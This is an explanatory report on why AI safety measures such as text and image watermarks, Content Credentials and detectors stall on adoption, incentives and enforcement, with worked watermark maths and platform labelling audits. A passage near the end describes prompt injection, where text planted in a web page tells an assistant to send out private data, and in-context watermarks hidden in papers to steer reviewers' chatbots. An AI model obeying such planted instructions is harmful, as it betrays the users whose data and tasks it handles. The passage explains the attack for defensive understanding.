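# AI safety problems first treated as technical that turned out to be institutional

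## What makes a safety problem technical or institutional?

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, and much of it is engineering. Researchers have built methods for marking AI-generated text and images, recording where a file came from, documenting a model's limits, reducing bias in automated decisions and testing models for dangerous abilities. Each of these areas had a usable method fairly early. Further progress depended on whether companies would adopt the method and pay for it, and whether anyone would check that they had.

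Watermarks on AI-made images and videos are a good example. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermark for images, a pattern that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. In a test on 10,000 marked images put through 30 common alterations, such as changes to colour, quality and geometry, the detector found the mark 99.98% of the time, compared with about 91% for the best competing method. It was set to raise a false alarm on about one unmarked image in 1,000. These are the developer's own figures, and they cover only everyday changes to an image. The team concedes that perfect security is impossible against somebody who sets out to remove the mark, but the method works by any ordinary standard.

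The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested what happens to a marked file when it is posted online. Reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, which are cryptographically signed metadata recording a file's origin. They posted it on eight large platforms, all of which stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which appeared in a description they had to click to open and did not mention AI.

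The two tests concern different kinds of mark, and metadata is much easier to lose than a pattern in the pixels. But a sturdier mark would not have been enough to get the clip identified. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI also embedded invisible markers in Sora videos but kept the detector for internal use, so platforms and viewers could not check for them. Gowal and colleagues likewise say their own system will not solve misinformation or impersonation alone, because all the major players would have to adopt such tools and show the results to the public.

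A technical fix is a method or device meant to remove a problem without first changing what people or organisations want or have to do. A problem is institutional if solving it depends on adoption, incentives, rules or enforcement, even when a working method exists. A rough test is whether the harm would continue even if the method worked perfectly. Most real problems are partly technical and partly institutional, and the balance shifts as the engineering improves, so the useful question is usually what currently prevents a solution.

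### Three failures that look alike

It is hard to tell from the outside why a safety measure has failed, because the harm continues whatever the reason. There are at least three possible reasons, and they require different remedies.

Sometimes the method does not work, as is currently the case with tools that try to recognise AI text by its style rather than by a planted mark. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three widely used ones in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, they caught almost all plain AI text but missed up to one text in five when a model imitated a particular author. Epoch AI did not test other ways of evading detection, such as paraphrasing tools and manual editing. Making these detectors better at catching imitations would take research, if it is possible at all, and persuading more schools or publishers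 to buy them would not help.

Sometimes a method works but nobody uses it, or too few of the people who matter do. The Sora clip is an example. Brendan Quinn, who runs the press-technology standards body IPTC, said in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that the platforms have the talent to implement Content Credentials tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Some evidence supports him. In the March 2026 audit that prompted the remark, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

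Sometimes people use the method and the outcome stays the same. Myers (2025), in *A.I. Videos Have Flooded Social Media. No One Was Ready*, wrote that Sora and similar apps were fooling millions of users "even when they include warning labels", but this is a reporter's judgement, unsupported by measurement. Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, which The Washington Post cites, found that labels did inform people that content was fake. Even so, a viewer who knows that a clip is fake may still share it, and the sharing may cause the harm.

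Confusing technical problems with institutional ones leads to remedies that fail or do harm. A law requiring the use of a detector that does not work spreads the detector's errors more widely, and another year of research on sturdier watermarks does not help if a platform never checks for them. The order of work also matters, because nobody can test in the field whether a label changes behaviour until the label appears.

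### When does a firm adopt a safety measure?

Adoption means that an organisation builds a measure into its ordinary product and keeps it there, so a pledge or a pilot does not count. Incentives are whatever makes adopting the measure better or worse for the organisation, such as sales, costs, reputation and legal risk. Enforcement means that somebody checks whether the organisation has adopted the measure, and that failing the check has consequences for the organisation.

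A simple inequality, the adoption condition, puts these together. A firm adopts when

B + pF > C + L

Here B is the firm's private benefit from the measure, p is the chance of being caught without it, F is the penalty for being caught, and C is what the measure costs to build and run. L is the first-mover penalty, which is what the firm loses to rivals if it adopts the measure and they do not.

The condition does not include the public's benefit. A firm could leave a watermark switched off even if it would spare other people a hundred times what it costs, because the firm does not collect that gain. Engineers are familiar with the terms on the right. Gowal and colleagues aimed to keep the extra time for marking an image to a single-digit percentage of generation time, which holds down C. They also observe that teams building generative models are keen to release their most powerful work,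 and that watermarking "can be an afterthought" in this race for quality, which is roughly how L appears inside a company.

An invented firm sells an image generator (all numbers here are made up, and amounts are in millions of dollars a year). Some business customers like marked images, so B is 2. Running the watermark costs 2. If the firm marks its images while its rivals do not, it loses customers worth 4. The fine for not marking is 20, and the chance of being caught is 5%.

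| Situation | B + pF | C + L | Does the firm adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals do not mark, p = 5% | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 | No |
| Rivals mark too, p = 5% | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Yes |
| Rivals do not mark, p = 25% | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Yes |

The watermark is the same in every row. If rivals don't watermark, the firm will do so only once p passes 20%, where the expected fine, pF, makes up the shortfall of 4. In theory, raising the fine above 80 and leaving p at 5% would have the same effect. In practice, a very large fine may deter less than its size suggests, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns and a regulator may hesitate to impose it.

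The first two rows also show that an industry can get stuck. A firm that marks alone loses 3, but if every firm marks, each is better off by 1 than without the measure, so a joint start might be enough. But if a firm could then drop its mark and win over customers who dislike marks, and those customers were worth more than 1 to it, it would do so. The others would have the same reason to follow, and the agreement would collapse unless somebody enforced it. Whether an industry needs only coordination or also enforcement therefore depends on how much those customers are worth to a firm, which outsiders can rarely observe.

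Rules are also hard to enforce. Since 2 August 2026 a California law has required large AI providers to offer the public a detector for their own output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* looked at thirteen companies and found no dedicated public tool at seven. Some of the seven may just have been late. But a statutory penalty does little to deter a firm that expects nobody to check, because the expected penalty, pF, is then close to zero however large F is.

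Platforms enforce rules as well as governments do. In December 2026 Instagram said that it would stop recommending users who post realistic AI images and videos without a label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). For a creator the penalty is lost audience. Instagram admitted that its systems "may not always get this right" and offered a review to users who think it has made a mistake. Penalising users who comply is unfair and also weakens the incentive to comply. If the checker imposes a penalty F on a share p of those who break the rule and a share q of those who follow it, complying reduces the expected penalty by only (p − q)F.

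In nearly every case below, it matters that a measure often needs several organisations, each with its own version of the inequality. OpenAI evidently found it worthwhile to attach credentials to the Sora clip, but the platforms, which have different costs and customers, did not find it worthwhile to keep them.

### The argument from the 1960s

The question of how far engineering can replace social change is much older than AI. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people individually behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, and that solving it means persuading all of them to behave differently.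 He thought technological problems were simpler because they involve far fewer decisions. For example, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore suggested turning social problems into technological ones wherever possible.

Weinberg thought the intra-uterine device was probably the most important new fix, because a woman using it had to decide on birth control only once, rather than every day as with the pill. Safer cars, he argued, would protect people who insisted on driving drunk. He called the hydrogen bomb "the nearest thing to a Quick Technological Fix" for war, since fear of it restrained leaders without making them better people. But he also called such fixes "incomplete and metastable", prone to replace one social problem with another, and he agreed with his critics that putting a fix into effect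 takes social action. He thought technology could widen the options and buy time.

Two years earlier, the government science advisers Wiesner and York (1964) had taken a gloomier view of the same bomb. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, they pointed out that both superpowers had steadily gained military power since the war but become less secure. It was their "considered professional judgment that this dilemma has no technical solution".

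Wiesner and York argued partly from arithmetic. In the Battle of Britain, shooting down a tenth of the attacking force was enough to win, because each bomber and crew then delivered only about ten loads before being lost. With thermonuclear missiles, an attacker can send ten at every target and needs only one to arrive, so a defence that stops 90% of them has failed. Their other argument was that attackers adapt to defences. When American engineers designed the Nike-Zeus system to shoot down warheads, designers of offensive missiles came up with decoys and multiple warheads, and the government abandoned Nike-Zeus. Wiesner and York placed their hopes in treaties, with the partial test ban of 1963 as a first step.

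The ecologist Garrett Hardin borrowed their phrase for *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in human values, and he argued that population growth had no technical solution. His model was a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as the remedy.

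War and population were thus among Weinberg's promising candidates, but the other writers argued that neither had a technical solution. They disagreed because they made different assumptions about how other people would behave. Weinberg mostly held behaviour constant and asked what a device could do in spite of it. On civil defence, he thought good shelters would stabilise the balance of terror, whereas Wiesner and York expected the other side to see a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike and act accordingly. Hardin's argument applies even without an enemy, because people can each gain from actions that harm them all, as the invented firms above do.

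A watermark would be a fix of Weinberg's kind if one company could adopt it once and it then worked without further decisions by anyone. In practice, the companies that run generators and platforms must each keep choosing to support it, under competition like that on Hardin's pasture, while forgers adapt as the missile designers did. Technical fixes can still succeed. Vaccines are a standard example, and Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, uses them to explain three rules that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed in 2008 for recognising problems that a fix can solve.

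### The cases

Text watermarking, which plants a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, is the clearest example of a method that worked before companies were willing to use it. Content Credentials, which record a file's origin and edits, depend on a chain of companies, any of which can drop the record before it reaches a viewer. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires AI output to be marked so that machines can detect it, which tests how much a legal requirement can help. Model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses, test results and limits, spread widely but often lacked detail. Methods for removing bias from classifiers ran into a disagreement about what fairness means. New York City required bias audits, which test whether a hiring tool selects or scores groups of people at different rates, and then had to get employers to carry them out. Evaluations of dangerous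 capabilities are the newest case. Companies tie them to safety frameworks, published policies that set out which safeguards or pauses a dangerous result should trigger. Safety fixes that spread without a legal mandate provide a comparison.

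## Why did text watermarks go unused after they worked?

By the end of 2022 OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark. In August 2024 it had still not added the watermark to ChatGPT, although Google had put a similar one into its Gemini chatbot that May. The reasons were partly technical, since text has less room for a hidden pattern than an image does, and heavy rewriting can destroy the pattern. But Google deployed its watermark despite the same weaknesses, and OpenAI also had survey evidence that a watermark could drive users away.

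### Replacing chance with a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's models in 2022 used about 100,000 of them. The model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The company's server then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The server adds that token to the text and repeats.

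A watermark can change only the source of randomness, leaving the model and its probabilities as they were. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), Scott Aaronson described such a scheme, which he had devised while on leave at OpenAI. The server replaces its random numbers with pseudorandom ones computed from a secret key and a short run of tokens. These look random without the key, but someone with the key can recompute them from the finished text and check whether the word choices follow them more closely than chance allows.

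Aaronson gave the exact rule in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. Suppose the model gives token i the probability p_i, and the key gives it a number r_i between 0 and 1. The server chooses the token with the largest value of

r_i^(1/p_i)

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. The first token scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315 and the second scores 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.410. The server chooses the second because its score is higher, even though the model gave it a lower probability.

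Over many such choices, the less likely token is still chosen only 40% of the time. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so an unlikely token needs a number close to 1 to be chosen. If the first token's number is r, that token is chosen whenever the second token's number is below r^(0.4/0.6), which averages 0.6 over all values of r from 0 to 1. To a reader without the key, each token therefore appears with the probability the model gave it, and quality does not suffer.

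The detector works without the prompt or the probabilities. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In the example, the chosen token adds 1.20, while the rejected one would have added 0.69. In unmarked text, r is a random number and the average contribution is 1. In marked text, the average is higher because the rule favours tokens with a high r. It is about 1.49 if every choice is a 60/40 split like this one. Over 200 tokens, unmarked text would score around 200, typically give or take 14, and marked text would score around 298, which unmarked text would almost never reach by chance.

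Short text gives the detector too few tokens to add up. Factual text is hard to mark even when it is long, because the model has little choice of words. In Aaronson's example, GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the". With a 99/1 split, the likely token nearly always wins whatever its r, and the average contribution per token in marked text is only about 1.05. Two hundred such tokens would score around 210, which unmarked text often reaches by chance. A list of the first 200 prime numbers is hard to mark for the same reason.

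Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows as 1/δ² × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are, and α is the accepted chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed, while reducing the chance of error requires comparatively little more. In tests of the prototype, which the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built, a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

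### Google's test on 20 million answers

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the text counterpart of its image watermark, also works when a token is chosen, but it uses a tournament to choose. Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* gives the example of a question about someone's favourite tropical fruit. Likely words such as "mango" and "banana" are entered many times, and a less likely word such as "lychee" only once or twice. The entries are paired off over several rounds, a score computed from the secret key decides each match, and the final winner goes into the text.

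Suppose the model gives mango a 60% chance and banana 40%, and the two entrants in a match are drawn at those odds. When the key favours mango, mango wins 84% of the time, losing only if both entrants are banana. When the key favours banana, mango wins only if both entrants are mango, which happens 36% of the time. The key favours each word equally often as the context changes, so mango is still chosen 60% of the time on average, matching the model's original probability. But the favoured word is chosen 74% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text, and a detector with the key can measure the difference.

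The company launched the mark in the Gemini app and website in May 2024 and described the method in Nature that October. For the paper, the researchers randomly sent live Gemini prompts to a marked or an unmarked version of the model. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), they compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million responses and found no noticeable difference. A small group of people also compared marked and unmarked answers side by side on qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and grammar. Their ratings showed no significant difference either, though such a small group could miss a slight one.

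Google's test on twenty million responses is good evidence that ordinary users do not find marked text worse. But a thumbs-up does not show whether the user would mind a teacher or an employer being able to detect the text. In terms of the adoption condition, Google showed that the cost C includes almost no loss of quality, but did not measure L, the first-mover penalty.

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) lists limits similar to those of Aaronson's method. The watermark survives cropping, small edits and mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. It is weaker when the response has little or no room for variation, such as naming the capital of France or reciting a Wordsworth poem. Google also released the code in a form ready for commercial use, so by late 2024 rivals could adopt a text watermark without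 inventing their own.

### What OpenAI's surveys asked

In 2022 Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include his scheme in future GPT releases. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had argued about a text watermark for roughly two years and that one had been ready for about a year. An insider told the paper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*).

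OpenAI's internal documents put the watermark's effectiveness at 99.9%. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) repeated the figure with its condition, "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". Justin Fisher, a commenter on the philosophy news site, objected that this reveals little about lightly edited work the length of a student's essay. He was right about the editing, but most essays would meet Aaronson's threshold of a few hundred tokens. A teacher still could not tell from the percentage alone how many honest students the detector would accuse.

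In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed people around the world about an AI detection tool, and supporters outnumbered opponents four to one. In a separate survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% believed such technology would lead to false accusations. The result that mattered commercially was that almost three in ten of these users expected to use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't", according to the Journal's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024).

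Some summaries of the survey left out the condition that a rival would not watermark its text. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) reported only that a detector would put off nearly a third of users. With the condition included, the figure is close to a direct estimate of the first-mover penalty, which is the usage a company would lose to rivals by watermarking first. It does not measure how many people would object if every chatbot watermarked its text. The estimate is rough, since people often do not do what they tell a survey they will, and using ChatGPT "less" could mean using it for one fewer essay a month or for none at all.

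The two surveys are consistent because most people would gain a little from being able to identify AI text, whereas some ChatGPT users would lose something they value. Of the two groups, only the users bring OpenAI revenue. According to The Decoder, staff last discussed the watermark in early June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because they feared for the company's "credibility as responsible actors" without one.

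### OpenAI's case against its own watermark

OpenAI gave different reasons in public. On the day of the Journal's report, it updated its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) to confirm that the watermark existed and was "highly accurate". The company said that local changes such as paraphrasing did little to weaken the watermark, but that changes to the whole text could remove it, which made it "trivial" for bad actors to get around. Theory offers no complete fix. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that no watermark can be guaranteed to survive every attacker without some loss of quality.

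How much this matters depends on whom the watermark is meant to catch. A well-funded propagandist would probably evade it, but a student in a hurry might not. Aaronson, a professor himself, told Axios in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that "most academic cheaters are pretty low effort". Willison answers that a determined cheat can use a chatbot that does not watermark. Both can be right, because a watermark on one popular chatbot would still catch people who do not bother to switch, at least until the workaround is widely known.

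OpenAI's other main worry was that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people whose first language is not English. A commenter on Language Log gave the example of a science professor at an American university who drafts routine emails with ChatGPT and then corrects them, which he says leaves him more time for his actual work. The harm to him would come from readers who treat any use of ChatGPT as cheating, not from the watermark flagging his own prose more often than other people's. More accurate detection would not help, because the detector would already be correct that he had used ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues suggest a mark that carries more detail than a yes or no, but readers would still have to decide how much help is acceptable.

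OpenAI also pointed out that even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a detector is widely used. If a detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000 and schools check 50 million honest essays, 50,000 students face a false accusation. The company preferred cryptographically signed metadata, which it said produces no false positives, but its research on metadata for text was at an early stage. It had also put sound and images first, because most people consider them riskier.

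It was also hard to decide who should hold the detector. Aaronson told Axios that the simplest option would be a web page where anyone could paste in text, but that OpenAI had been wary of this from the beginning because attackers could use the page too. Publishing the key would also let people forge the watermark and make it seem that ChatGPT had written something it had not. If OpenAI kept the key private, outsiders would have to trust its answers, even when those answers could embarrass the company. Aaronson did not know how to build a version with a public key for checking text and a private key for marking it.

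These defects do not explain the delay by themselves. Aaronson said in his 2022 lecture that paraphrasing by another AI would defeat the scheme, and he still wanted OpenAI to release it. Google released a watermark with similar limits. It seems more likely that the defects and the surveys together caused the delay. A watermark that misses determined cheats and needs a carefully guarded detector benefits its owner less, so a smaller loss of customers is enough to outweigh the benefit.

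### The same choice with two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar chatbots. Watermarking its text would bring either firm a net benefit of 3 after running costs, perhaps from schools that prefer a detectable product. If only one firm watermarks, it loses customers worth 10 to the other. The table shows one firm's results compared with a market in which neither watermarks, and the same numbers apply to its rival.

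| | Rival marks | Rival does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| Firm marks | +3 | −7 |
| Firm does not mark | +10 | 0 |

The firm does better without a watermark whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 3 if the rival uses one, and 0 instead of −7 if the rival does not. The rival reasons the same way, so neither uses a watermark and both get 0, though each would get 3 if both used one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing to start on the same day would not solve it, because either firm could gain 7 by breaking the agreement.

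If the customers at stake were worth only 2, both firms would mark without any agreement, because marking would earn each firm 1 instead of 0 if its rival didn't mark, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival did. OpenAI's survey suggests that the loss to a firm that marks alone (the top right cell) was more than trivial, but it doesn't show whether that loss outweighed the benefit.

Even if every large company watermarked its text, some customers who dislike watermarks could switch to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. If each of the two firms lost more than 3 this way, both would be worse off than if neither used watermarks, and they would have no reason to want an agreement. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) adds that the party paying to embed a mark is often not the one that benefits from checking it, so even a valuable watermark may be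 worth little to the firm that has to install it.

But Google marked Gemini's text while ChatGPT's remained unmarked, which a firm should not do according to the table. Google's numbers must have differed from the table's, or Google must have thought they did. One plausible reason is that a hidden mark bothers users only if somebody can read it. In August 2024 Google's text detector was still in beta testing and not widely available, according to Daily Nous, so a student had little to fear from Gemini's mark. Restricting access to the detector lowers the penalty for marking first, but also removes most of the public benefit, since teachers and readers cannot check text for the mark.

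### Can a scheme suit the people who run it?

Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to persuade companies to watermark everything and should look for uses that the operator wants anyway. They name four barriers to text watermarks: competitive risk, control of the detector, weak robustness and the failure to credit human effort. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped robustness from the version they published the following July. In both versions, the central problem is that a watermark meant to prevent misuse benefits the provider little and may drive users elsewhere.

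AI companies have more reason to watermark text when they or their customers benefit directly. A company could use a watermark to recognise its own models' output when it collects text from the web and keep that output out of its training data, where too much of it can damage later models. Users need not notice the watermark, and the company needs no public detector. An organisation could also ask for watermarks in summaries of its confidential documents so that it can trace leaks, and offering this may attract business for the AI company.

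Liu and colleagues favour the in-context watermark for catching cheats. A conference organiser hides an instruction in a paper before sending it to reviewers. If a reviewer breaks the rules and gives the file to a chatbot, the model follows the instruction and writes a review that contains a pattern. One version tells the model to prefer words that begin with certain letters. If those letters normally begin half of all words, a 200-word review should contain about 100 such words, and one with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that. Only the organiser has the detector, and the AI company just has to build models that follow instructions well.

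That last condition is less reliable than it looks. Attackers can also hijack an AI system by hiding instructions in a document, for example by planting text in a web page that tells an assistant to send out private data. Security engineers call this prompt injection, and AI companies have good reason to train their models to ignore it. A company that succeeds will probably disable the organiser's watermark too. The successful tests that Liu and colleagues cite used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are now well out of date, so current models may respond differently.

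Liu and colleagues compare their idea to the pattern that photocopiers detect to block the copying of banknotes, and suggest that AI companies could agree on a similar signal with universities and conferences. A registered signal would be easier to distinguish from an attack. But every major company would have to honour it, and a dishonest reviewer could use a model from one that did not, so the adoption problem would remain on a smaller scale.

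The uses of watermarks that best suit an operator tend to solve the operator's own problem. Watermarks can help an AI company keep its training data clean or help a document's owner trace leaks, but neither use helps a newspaper reader tell whether a machine wrote an article. Matching watermarking schemes to operators' incentives can therefore get them into use without doing much about the harm that prompted the research.

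*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) proposes keeping watermarks for a public purpose, measuring how much AI content is in circulation without identifying individual users. People have less reason to leave a provider that watermarks its text if nobody intends to accuse them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a similar suggestion to Axios in 2024. He said regulators had no way to know what share of posts on Facebook or X came from AI, and that finding out would be much easier if the five largest providers marked their output. Users would still have to trust whoever holds the watermark key to use it only for counting, and the count would miss text from models that don't watermark.

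Liu and colleagues also argue that regulation alone is not enough, because it is slow and applies only within borders, while open models are available everywhere. They acknowledge the opposing view that the harms of AI misuse are spread too widely for any market to reward preventing them. OpenAI's later conduct gives some support to both sides. In October 2026 the company said in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the EU AI Act.

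## Why do Content Credentials rarely reach the viewer?

A Content Credential is signed metadata that has to pass through several companies' systems on its way to a viewer, and any of them can lose it. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations began developing Content Credentials in 2021. In October 2023 Leica sold the first consumer camera that wrote them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI added them to its image generator in 2024, and later that year argued for signed metadata over text watermarks. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which runs the standard, has over 300 members.

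### One picture, from creation to checking

Suppose someone makes a picture with ChatGPT, crops it and posts it online. According to C2PA (2025), the generator attaches a credential containing statements about the picture, called assertions. Two kinds are compulsory. An actions assertion lists what happened to the file, in this case that generative AI created it. A hard binding ties the statements to the file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's data. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so a credential copied onto a different picture will not match it.

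The generator then signs the whole set with a private key that OpenAI keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate naming OpenAI as the key's owner. Websites use the same kind of certificate to prove their identity to a browser. Certificates expire, so the generator can add a timestamp from an independent authority to show that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

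Cropping the picture changes its data, so the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard computes a new hash, records the edit and signs a new credential with its own key. The new credential preserves the history by listing the original picture as an "ingredient". Software that does not support the standard may delete the credential or leave it attached with a hash that no longer matches.

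To check a credential, a browser, app or website recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. It also checks that the certificate's issuer is on C2PA's trust list, because otherwise a forger could create a certificate in OpenAI's name. C2PA lists only issuers that meet its requirements. Since 2025 it has also run a conformance programme that assesses the products that write and check credentials.

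### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that a listed signer made the statements in it about this exact file, and that nobody has altered the file or the statements since. It does not prove that the statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

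Nikon had a more serious problem in 2025, soon after it added credentials to its Z6III camera. A photographer found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed picture from an image the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued. The hash and the signature had worked as designed, but the signed record of where the picture came from was false. Engineers can fix a fault like this, so it was an ordinary technical failure.

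A missing credential proves nothing. The camera may be too old to write one, or the photographer may have turned the feature off. Screenshots don't preserve the credential, and a forger can delete it.

### How the losses add up

Content Credentials benefit a viewer only if five parties each do their part. The table tracks 1,000 AI images through each step, using invented percentages.

| Who must act | What they must do | Share that do it | Images left |
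|---|---|---|---|
| AI company (or camera maker) | Attach a credential | 60% | 600 |
| Editing software | Keep it and sign any changes | 70% | 420 |
| Platform | Preserve it after upload | 40% | 168 |
| Browser or app | Check it and show a label | 50% | 84 |
| Viewer | Notice and understand the label | 50% | 42 |

Every step in the table has a success rate of at least 40%, but only about 4% of the images end with an informed viewer. Perfecting any single step would still leave most images without one. If every AI company attached credentials, the number of images that end with an informed viewer would rise from 42 to 70. If every platform preserved credentials instead, it would rise to 105.

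A viewer can learn little from a missing label. Suppose a feed contains these 1,000 AI images and 1,000 ordinary photographs. Labels appear on 84 of the AI images, so 916 of the 1,916 unlabelled pictures, or 48%, are AI. That is only slightly below the 50% share of AI images in the whole feed.

Multiplying the shares assumes that the steps are independent, but they often are not, because one company can control several of them. In the March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, as IPTC reported. Meta, which owns Instagram, marked these images with an older metadata field, and Indicator found no sign that it was adding Content Credentials, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. An image that stays within one company's products can therefore be more likely to be labelled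 than the table suggests, while one that moves between companies may be less likely.

The last step, whether viewers read the label, is the hardest to measure. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts a label view whenever the app displays the label, whether or not anybody reads it.

### Which generators mark their images?

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) audited 50 widely used image generators. They asked each one for a harmless picture ("A PhD student") and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and known watermarks, and read the companies' documentation and any public code.

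Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used a machine-readable mark, and only five of those used the C2PA standard. Nine put a visible label on the picture, but five of the nine let the user remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. That left four systems (8%) with a visible label that stayed on.

Of the ten systems from firms that ran their own models, eight marked their images. Of the other 40, most of which were built on somebody else's model, only 11 did, and five of those marked only some images. Marks were often missing when a model was used outside its developer's own product. Stability AI, for instance, marked images in its own app, but the researchers found no mark when they ran several of its models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

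Rijsbosch and his co-authors think incentives explain the pattern. Many of the large firms also run a social network, a search engine or another media platform, so they gain from being able to recognise AI images, which could otherwise clutter their sites or degrade the data they use to train new models. A company that runs a small app on a rented model has less use for a mark. In the adoption condition, B is larger for the big firms.

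Visible labels are cheap and easy to add, so the researchers attribute their scarcity to their effect on the product. Some small firms make money from customers' dislike of labels by putting them on free images and selling a plan that removes them. These firms benefit from a label only as long as people will pay to remove it.

The audit did not test this explanation against others. Large firms also have more engineers and attract more attention from regulators and reporters, so their costs and their chance of being caught may differ. The audit may also have missed marks that companies kept secret. But the difference between eight in ten and about one in four is large, and the group with the lower rate includes the small apps that someone avoiding marks might choose.

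### What happens at the platforms?

The eight platforms that stripped the credential from The Washington Post's Sora clip in 2025 could have used it to identify the clip as AI-generated, because it contained the words "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". The Post noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sat on the standard's steering committee, and that TikTok was a member. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. Google responded that adoption would take time.

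Platforms have practical reasons for removing credentials. They resize and compress uploads, which changes the data so that it no longer matches the credential's hash. To keep the record valid, a platform has to sign a new credential declaring the changes, just as an editing program does. Many platforms also delete metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy, since a photo's metadata can reveal where somebody lives.

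A platform could still read the credential before deleting it and then show a label, but its incentive to do so is weak and may even be negative. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people engaged less with posts that carried an AI label. A platform that earns money from attention therefore has some reason not to check carefully for credentials.

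Even so, platforms have improved. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator checked 516 posts on five platforms and found correct labels on 169, about a third. All the platforms except Instagram did better in its March 2026 audit. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and their colleagues posted 17 files from ten AI tools and checked for labels 24 hours later. They posted only the eight videos to YouTube.

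| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) in September. The two tests used different sets of tools, so small changes between the columns mean little. Instagram's rise is probably real, however, because in September it labelled every file from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used.

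Labelling was still inconsistent. YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed an OpenAI video in September, and it missed one from Grok, the AI model offered on X. Some labels are also easy to overlook. In a wider collection of public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

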